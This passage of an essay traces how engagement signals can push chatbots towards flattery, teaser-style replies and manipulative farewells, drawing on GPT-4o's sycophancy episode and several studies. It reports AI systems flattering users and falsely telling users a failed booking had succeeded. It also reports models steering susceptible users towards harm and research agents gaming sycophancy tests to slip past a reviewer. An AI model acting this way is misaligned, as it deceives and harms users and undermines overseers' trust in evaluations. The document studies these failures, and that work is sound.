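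OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The second explanation, published on May 2, detailed the added reward and announced new release rules. OpenAI would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It would also add sycophancy tests, invite some users to try models before release, and describe known limitations when it announced updates.

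### The version that brought people back

Later reporting added that return visits had helped the flattering version win. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had made many candidate versions of the update and A/B tested the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees said users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

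OpenAI's own account is consistent with this, since it lists "usage patterns" among what it measures in A/B tests. Neither account says that OpenAI used return visits as a reward in training. The company seems to have used them to help choose among finished models, much as Upworthy used clicks to help choose among finished headlines.

The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. The team thought HH validated users too readily and did too much to keep conversations going.

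The rollback didn't end the flattery. It restored a version from late March, called GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. In August the company introduced GPT-5, which validated users less.

The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases can't show how often flattery causes a crisis or what would have happened without the chatbot.

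### Whether raters prefer agreement

Researchers had connected flattery to human ratings before the GPT-4o update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five chatbot models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user answered "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models' accuracy fell by up to 27%.

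To find out why, the researchers examined 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and friendliness, and a statistical model used the differences to predict which reply people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful replies.

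The team then used 266 common misconceptions to test the program that had scored replies in the training of Claude 2. It scored a reply that agreed with the user above a plain correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the agreeing replies, because the corrections gave no explanation and the researchers had chosen each agreeing reply as the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

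More recent evidence suggests that the preference for agreement is real but small. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, compared three public collections of human ratings. The researchers used a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The last column of the table below leaves out ties.

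| Collection | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Share more agreeable, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 58.9% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52.5% |

The first two collections are close to the 60% in the earlier calculation. With the third, the same pressure of 10 would raise flattering replies from 20% to only about 40%, instead of 94%. Not all of these preferences are for flattery, because people often favoured agreement most when the user was right, and a chatbot should agree with a correct claim.

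The source of the ratings matters most when the user is wrong. When the grader judged a moral or interpersonal claim invalid, Chatbot Arena voters preferred the more agreeable reply 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, annotators preferred the less agreeable reply 2.3 points more often. Chatbot Arena's votes come from people judging replies to their own messages, as ChatGPT's thumbs-ups do, while Community Alignment's come from annotators in five countries in a study of diverse values. People may find flattery less attractive when it is directed at someone else.

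Flattery also has causes other than human ratings. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an automated judge, instructions that emphasised values like empathy and supportiveness led to about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played them down. Putting a description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. This may help explain OpenAI's observation that memory sometimes made ChatGPT's flattery worse.

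### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a company trains a chatbot directly on its users' reactions. The researchers used a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the replies with especially good or bad ratings, then started again with the new model.

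In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a flight and the booking system returned an error. The users couldn't see the error and tended to rate the chatbot badly when it told them. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when simulated users rewarded it for supporting what they wanted to do.

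Few real people would reward such advice, so the researchers made only some of the users respond well to it. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while it behaved normally with everyone else. Unlike a newspaper, which has to show careful and gullible readers the same headline, a chatbot can give each user a different reply, so an average over all users could easily hide the problem.

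Adding safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce such behaviour, but does not show that it did so in ChatGPT. The researchers made susceptible users easier to identify by describing them as gullible or overdependent, and real users may give fewer clues.

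### What flattery does to users

People can prefer a flattering chatbot even when its advice makes them behave worse. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, while the models did so about 87% of the time on average, a gap of 48 percentage points. The Decoder reports gaps of 38 to 55 points for individual models. These rates count only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, and a typical model gave such replies to fewer than 900 of the 3,027 requests.

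The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They selected posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict with another person and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a chatbot that endorsed their actions or one that didn't. Participants then rated their views on seven-point scales.

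| Rating | Difference with the flattering chatbot |
|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10% lower |
| Quality of the replies | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again for similar questions | 13% higher |

The other two experiments, in which 1,605 people responded to imagined conflicts, had similar results. Telling people that the advice came from an AI lowered their trust in it but not its effect on their judgment. Many described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", which suggests that they hadn't recognised the flattery.

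These experiments compared the flattering chatbot with one that disapproved of what the person had done, so some of the difference in ratings could reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery. The researchers left out a neutral chatbot because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. They also measured people's intentions immediately after one conversation, not whether they later apologised or came back to the chatbot. But the result fits the reports that people returned more often to HH.

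Ratings from real conversations point the same way. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgments or important personal decisions to the chatbot. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of these problems got thumbs-ups at an above-average rate. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

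Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had validated and acted on them. Someone who still believes such a theory has no reason to go back and give the reply a thumbs-down.

### Training models to flatter less

One remedy is to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. In the earlier calculation, subtracting 0.41 from the score of every flattering reply would keep their share at 20%, whatever the pressure. But if the company can't tell whether the user is right, such a penalty could also discourage the chatbot from confirming true beliefs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend collecting ratings from a more representative group of people and checking that the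 data doesn't reward agreement when users need correcting.

AI systems can now search for remedies themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten problems, including sycophancy. For up to 48 hours, the agents proposed ways to train a small model, tried each for about 30 minutes on one chip, and shared the results. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's scores in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

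For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on those of its own answers that didn't give in to the user. The best method for each of the ten problems also improved results on a test the agents had never seen and on a larger model. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, though each researcher had only one attempt.

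In extra runs on sycophancy, the full set-up closed only 23% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one in one comparison, and 29% in another. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains would survive long training on other tasks. Some of the flattery might return if a company later trained the same model on users' thumbs-up ratings.

These tests define sycophancy as giving in to a user's false belief, because a program can check that against the facts. A model could pass them all and still tell someone they were right to stop speaking to their sister. The tests are also proxies, and some agents tried to exploit them. One planned to create training data that imitated a sycophancy test, with the wording varied so that the reviewer wouldn't object. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and no attempt to copy a test ranked among the top three methods.

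### Compared with clickbait

Flattery meets all three conditions for an exploited proxy. First, a chatbot can win approval without helping the user, as Cheng's experiments found. Second, flattery is easier than giving better advice, because "has potential" suits almost any business plan, while useful criticism requires knowing what is wrong with a particular plan. Third, reinforcement learning, followed by A/B tests that choose between the trained models, finds this easier way to win approval without anyone having to intend it, as with Upworthy's headline tests.

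Clickbait and chatbot flattery both come from treating an immediate reaction as a sign of benefit, but OpenAI had far more control than Facebook. Facebook spent years demoting headlines from outside publishers, who kept rewriting them, looked for gaps in its filters or reopened under other names. OpenAI controlled the model that wrote ChatGPT's replies. It replaced that model for everyone in about a day and could also change the reward that had encouraged the flattery.

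OpenAI may find flattery harder to notice than Facebook found clickbait. A reader who clicks on an empty article usually finds out within seconds, and Facebook could see some of those readers come straight back. Someone who gets a flattering answer may stay pleased with it. In a made-up example, 1,000 people show a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw, and another 1,000 show the same plan to a more flattering chatbot.

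| | Frank chatbot | Flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Give a thumbs-up | 50 | 90 |
| Come back the next day | 400 | 450 |
| Find the flaw before spending money | 700 | 200 |

Counting the readers who stayed could put the clear library headline first, but with the chatbot the later measure also favours flattery. To detect this, the company would need to know what happened to the businesses, and even the owners might blame bad luck rather than the chatbot. For the same reason, OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction may not be enough. Although it would catch flattery that people come to resent, it would miss flattery they still believe.

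People noticed HH's flattery because it was so extreme. Milder flattery could last much longer, and some users want it. They complained that GPT-5 was cold, and in October 2025 Altman said ChatGPT could be more like a friend again. Fortune (2026) reported protests from GPT-4o's remaining fans when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day, and they may have valued its warmth more than its flattery.

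Competition from other chatbots also gives OpenAI a reason to please its users. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer model wasn't connecting with people, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said the company tracks whether people return because it shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". But in an earlier month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't prove that heavy use was harmful, because lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more. Still, it is a reason not to treat frequent visits as evidence that a chatbot is good for people.

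## 2025–2026: teaser-style replies in ChatGPT and OpenAI's attempt to reduce them

A chatbot can get people to send more messages by being useful or by leaving something out. In March 2026, ChatGPT users complained that its answers had begun to end like Upworthy headlines. These teaser-style replies end by hinting at withheld information so that the user will ask for it. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes an answer about the wolf cut, a shaggy 1970s-inspired hairstyle, that ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make" that could ruin the haircut, without naming the mistake.

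### From questions to hints

ChatGPT's earlier closing lines were mostly offers phrased as questions. A writer on longform.social recalls that practically every answer ended with one, such as an offer to draw up a 10-week meal plan for the family. They didn't mind relevant questions but found the constant ones "borderline obsessive". In *Feedback on Forced Follow-Up Prompts in ChatGPT*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a daily user compared the offers to scaffolding left up after the builders had finished.

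OpenAI had wanted ChatGPT to take more initiative. Its *Model Release Notes* for April 25, 2025 describe GPT-4o as "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". But this update also made the model flatter users, and OpenAI withdrew it within days, so it can't by itself explain how later models ended their answers.

By August 2025 OpenAI may have been trying to stop the questions. TechBriefly (2025) reported that a Reddit user had posted what was supposedly GPT-5's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before each conversation. It banned "would you like me to", "if you want, I can" and five similar phrases. According to a copy in siddh's *chatgpt*, the model was to take an obvious next step without asking, such as writing three playful examples instead of offering to write some. The leak may not be genuine. Dataconomy noted that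 users of Hacker News, a forum for programmers, suspected it was a decoy.

If the ban was real, it didn't last or didn't work, because OpenAI's own publicity for a new model in March 2026 included two answers that ended with an "If you want, I can also" offer. The announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), compared the new model with GPT-5.2 Instant on a question about the winter's biggest baseball signing and why it mattered for the sport's long-term outlook. The older model offered to break down whether the deal improved competitive balance "or quietly undermines it". The new one offered to explain why the offseason "felt quieter than expected despite huge implications". OpenAI praised the second answer for its relevance and didn't comment on either ending.

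Some users thought the endings of ChatGPT's replies had become more manipulative. *Has anyone noticed the fear-driven prompt suggestions that GPT5.3 makes?*, a Hacker News post, said that older versions had listed a few related topics, while GPT-5.3 gave vague warnings. After one coding question, it mentioned "two small tweaks" that would keep another AI program from leaving half of the old system behind, but did not describe them.

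### The update of March 16

Thirteen days after the launch, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI said in the release note that the update "reduces teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…", "I can tell you these three things that…" and "You'll never believe…", which is a stock clickbait phrase. It didn't say how common such endings had been, how much rarer they became, or what it had changed to reduce them.

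In May a new default model replaced GPT-5.3 Instant. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), it "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions", but the company again gave no figure. None of the four sample answers in the announcement, two from each model, ends with a teaser, but OpenAI chose them and the sample is very small.

The model release notes from then until August 2026 don't mention teasers again, and neither do the October entries in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Ordinary offers haven't disappeared. OpenAI warns developers using its GPT-6.2 models that when a user's intent is unclear, the model "may propose a next step and wait".

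### A useful offer and a withheld answer

Suppose someone asks for a soup recipe. The chatbot gives the whole recipe and adds, "I can convert the quantities to cups." The person knows what is being offered and can make the soup without it. If the chatbot converted everything unasked, most readers would have to scroll past a second list of ingredients.

AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Now Withholds Answers to Bait Users Into Follow-Up Prompts* describes a different case from Reddit. A user asked for cars that met certain requirements. ChatGPT gave a list, then offered to reveal "three even better cars". Those three were the best answer to the question, so they belonged in the list.

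Other endings are harder to classify. In TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions*, the writer asked what a heart valve replacement was and got a complete, illustrated answer. ChatGPT then offered four more topics. Three, including survival rates, were things a patient might want to know. The fourth was famous people who had had the operation, with the comment "there are quite a few", and the writer spent half an hour reading about celebrities. ChatGPT hadn't withheld any of the answer, but it had created a curiosity gap about something the writer had never wondered about.

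Whether an offer is fair also depends on what the user asked. Offering to discuss competitive balance would be reasonable if the user had only asked which player signed where. But the user in OpenAI's example had asked about the sport's long-term outlook, which includes competitive balance.

A chatbot's teaser can refer to information that doesn't exist yet. Upworthy's editors wrote headlines for videos they had already watched, but a language model writes its answer piece by piece, so it can mention "one very specific mistake" before it has produced a description of it. If the user asks, the model has to produce something that fits, whether or not stylists make such a mistake.

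### Evidence for the system prompt

One possible cause is a line in ChatGPT's system prompt. The best evidence comes from *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a blog post by a researcher about to join Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The question "How can I rake my yard?" often led to teasers on ChatGPT. The researcher asked GPT-5 models the same question 450 times without any system prompt, and none of the answers ended with a teaser. That result would have been unlikely if the true rate had been above about 0.7%.

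The researcher also put a random selection of general questions to eight models from three companies. Another model classified the 864 answers and labelled three as bait, but the researcher checked those three and decided that none of them were.

| Models, without a system prompt | Answers | Offered extra work | Ended with a teaser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gemini models | 230 | 7% | 0 |
| Three Claude models | 142 | 17% | 0 |
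| GPT-5.3 Chat | 126 | 19% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 57% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 71% | 0 |

These results suggest that offers and teasers have different causes. Some models offered extra work in most of their answers without any instructions, so that behavior must have come from training. The teasers seem to have depended on something else that was present on ChatGPT. But distinguishing teasers from offers takes judgment, and a classifier might have counted the baseball endings as offers.

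The timing also suggests that the system prompt caused the teasers. The researcher got a teaser about raking from ChatGPT on March 16 and couldn't get one on March 17. Judging by posts on Twitter, several GPT-5 models had started writing teasers at about the same time, and all of them seemed to have stopped. A change to shared instructions could have this effect overnight, while retraining several models takes longer. The researcher calls this part of the argument "pretty speculative", and the GPT-5.2 example in OpenAI's launch post shows that at least some hints of this kind came before GPT-5.3.

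A quick fix doesn't prove that the prompt was the cause, either. When GPT-4o became too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI first changed its system prompt, although the fault was in the trained model. Willison (2025) published both versions in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. OpenAI later confirmed that the new prompt was a temporary workaround and that the old prompt's instruction to "match the user's vibe" hadn't caused the flattery, though it had looked like an obvious cause.

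A better test would be to run the same model with ChatGPT's system prompt from early March, then remove one line at a time. If the teasers stopped when a particular line was removed, that line was necessary, though perhaps not sufficient. An instruction to make suggestions more specific or interesting could produce teasers in a model already trained to offer something after most answers, but have little effect on one that wasn't. The researcher also notes that some hidden result of reinforcement learning may have made the behaviour easy to trigger.

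### Evidence for training, and for imitation

Training on users' reactions could also have produced teasers, depending on which reactions were rewarded. The complaints suggest that many people would not give a thumbs-up to an answer that held something back. Rewarding the model when the user sends another message would favour teasers much more clearly, because someone who wants to know about the other three cars has to send one. OpenAI has said that it used thumbs-ups as a reward for GPT-4o, but it hasn't said that it rewards a model for getting another message.

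If OpenAI chose between finished versions of ChatGPT partly by how much people used them, as it seems to have done with GPT-4o, that choice could have favored teasers. OpenAI also adjusts ChatGPT's default settings in response to what users do. In January 2026 it shortened the time that GPT-5.2 spent thinking before an answer because it had observed that users preferred faster replies. In the same month it rewrote the system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant "more conversational". There is no public evidence that OpenAI compared two prompts and kept the one that led to longer conversations, but if it did, the teasers could come from a system prompt and still be the result of a click-like signal.

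A third possible explanation is that ChatGPT imitates web text. Language models are trained on text that includes years of clickbait, and "one specific mistake" is a familiar formula from such headlines. This probably explains where ChatGPT got the wording, but there must be another reason why teasers became so noticeable in March 2026, and why eight models that must have been trained on plenty of clickbait produced none in 864 answers.

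The system prompt is the most likely immediate cause, based on this evidence. It is not known why OpenAI would have adopted a prompt with that effect, or whether it knew about the effect beforehand.

### What OpenAI says it optimises for

Seven months before the complaints, OpenAI had denied trying to keep people talking. It wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about "time spent or clicks" than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often "a sign it worked". The company also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

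The teaser about the cars failed by the standard of getting things done, since the user needed two messages to get what one could have provided. But OpenAI also said it paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are a less direct signal than clicks, and their effect on teasers is hard to predict. Some people will come back less often because the endings annoy them, while others may get into the habit of asking one more question.

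TechRadar's writer, who had lost half an hour to the subject of celebrity surgery, was "convinced" that the endings were there to prolong conversations rather than to help. That suspicion is reasonable, but the endings' effect on one reader isn't evidence of why the model wrote them.

OpenAI has financial reasons both to limit conversations and to prolong them. A subscriber pays the same amount however many messages they send, and OpenAI pays for the computing power behind each reply, so a pointless extra exchange loses money unless it makes the subscriber more likely to keep paying. OpenAI argued in its 2025 statement that people would stay subscribed long term if ChatGPT helped them. Advertising gives the company a reason to prolong conversations, because longer ones have more places for ads. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, about a month before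 the complaints about teasers.

The timing is weak evidence that the ads led to the teasers, though it makes the suspicion understandable. An incentive can only affect the product through someone's decision or a measurement, and no decision or measurement connecting the ads to the teasers has come to light. OpenAI also reduced the teasers nine days after the Reddit discussion, which it would have had less reason to do if they were earning it money.

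### Companion apps that won't let people leave

The best experimental evidence that a chatbot can keep people talking by withholding information comes from companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when a user says goodbye.

The study first measured how often people say goodbye, using a program that searched past conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "talk to you later". It found at least one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an old general chatbot, and in about 12% of those in two newer collections. People were more likely to say goodbye after exchanging more messages, and over half did in very long conversations.

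The team then tested six popular apps, including Replika, Character.ai and Chai. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion and then sending a farewell. Of 1,200 farewells, 37% got a manipulative reply of one of six kinds. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving. Others used a curiosity gap, as when a companion mentioned a selfie it had taken that day and asked if the user wanted to see it.

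In experiments with 3,300 American adults, chatbots' manipulative farewells increased engagement after people said goodbye by up to 14 times. The multiple is so large partly because people normally do very little after a goodbye. If they send an average of 0.1 messages after a neutral farewell, 14 times as many is still only 1.4. More importantly, curiosity and anger explained the increase and enjoyment didn't, but a company that measured only messages or minutes would still have counted it as a success.

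The tactics could also hurt the company, because in a final experiment they made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app or speak badly of it. Needy or coercive replies had the strongest effects. Companies may therefore be more tempted to use milder curiosity hooks, which cause less resentment.

These findings apply only partly to ChatGPT. A companion app plays a character who can be hurt when the user leaves, and it appeals to the user at that moment. ChatGPT's teasers came after ordinary answers about haircuts and code, whether or not the user was about to leave. But the experiments do show that withholding information can keep people in a conversation they had decided to end.

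### A test of chatbots in ordinary conversation

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots treat people, covering nine kinds of behaviour. One is "engagement hooks", defined as any tactic that extends the conversation, encourages return visits or fosters dependency beyond what the user asked for. Others include flattery and claiming to have a human life.

The researchers used AI models to find real messages to ChatGPT that had led to bad replies. They also had models rewrite other messages to make bad replies more likely. This gave them 969 opening messages and 3,147 checks, each testing whether the reply to a particular message showed a particular behaviour. They ran the test on 26 models.

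Overall, Grok-3 failed 67.3% of the checks, GPT-5.5 failed 27.2%, and Grok-4.7, released 19 months after Grok-3, failed 13.8%. The most common failures across the 26 models were not disclosing that the chatbot was an AI, offering the chatbot as a replacement for human relationships, and flattery; engagement hooks were not in the top three.

These figures are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user sees a teaser. Huang and colleagues kept only messages that had already drawn a bad reply from at least one older model, so the rates are much higher than they would be for randomly chosen messages. They also restricted the test to casual chat, which excludes most requests like the ones about cars and code. The test is more useful for comparing models, and the progress of the Grok models suggests that companies can greatly reduce this whole group of behaviours.

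### Teasers and the three conditions

In a made-up example, 1,000 people ask a chatbot for cars that meet their needs, and it lists all eight good ones. Another 1,000 ask the same question, and it lists five and hints that three better ones exist.

| | Complete list | List with a teaser |
|---|---|---|
| Send another message | 250 | 550 |
| See all eight cars | 1,000 | 450 |
| Choose a car that suits them | 700 | 600 |

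If the company counts messages, the teaser scores much higher, although fewer people end up with a suitable car. This meets the first condition for an exploited proxy, that something can raise the signal without serving the user, and the experiments on farewells support it. The second condition also holds, because adding a one-sentence hint and leaving out three cars is less work than describing them, while a better answer to the original question requires knowing more about cars.

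The third condition is that some process finds the trick. A/B testing found it for Upworthy's headlines, and OpenAI has described the reward that contributed to ChatGPT's flattery. The process behind the teasers is undocumented, and the sentence about wolf cuts is consistent with two explanations. An employee may have written an instruction that had an unexpected side effect, and OpenAI removed it when people complained, in which case no proxy was involved. Or OpenAI may have kept a prompt or a model because it got more messages, in which case ChatGPT repeated the history of clickbait quite closely.

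A single teaser usually does less harm than a clickbait headline, at least to people who respond to it. They send one more message and may get exactly what they were promised. As with the vague library headline, people who ignore the teaser can lose more. A reader who assumes the list of five cars is complete might buy one of them without learning that a better car was left out.

### Whether other wording would take its place

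Facebook's classifier looked for phrases, which publishers could avoid by rewording. A filter built from OpenAI's three examples would have the same weakness. The hints about the wolf cut and the cars contain none of the three phrases; the one about the cars ended with "Let me know if you would like to see them". The filter would also flag honest offers such as "If you want, I can convert the quantities to cups", which begins with the first phrase on the list.

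OpenAI's release note concerns "phrasing", but the company could have removed an instruction or trained the model on better endings rather than simply banning those words. Unlike Facebook, OpenAI has no outside publishers looking for new wording. If an instruction caused the teasers, deleting it should end them permanently.

If a measure of continued conversation led to the teasers, the habit would probably return in another form. ChatGPT's closing lines since 2025 could be read that way. Replies first ended with questions, which were then apparently banned. Hints followed, then an update against hints, and in May another promise of fewer follow-up questions. But these steps involved several models, and nobody has published a count of how often each kind of ending occurred. Users who try to suppress the endings have had partial success. TechRadar's writer told ChatGPT not to suggest related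 topics, deeper dives or extras of any kind, a much broader instruction than a list of phrases, but still got some.

Whatever replaces teasers might not look like a teaser. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of people who used chatbots very heavily, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After a message expressing romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as after other messages. They also lasted longer after the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient. The researchers allowed for how far into the conversation each message came, but people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to get such messages. Still, a company that rewarded long conversations could end up encouraging any of these behaviours, even if it removed phrases like "You'll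 never believe".

In October 2026 OpenAI began testing a feature in Codex, its coding product, that writes a suggested next message in the user's message box rather than in the answer. The user can accept it by pressing Tab, edit it or switch the feature off. The feature withholds nothing, because the user sees the whole suggestion before deciding. But it makes sending another message easier, so a rise in messages after its introduction wouldn't show whether people were getting more done.
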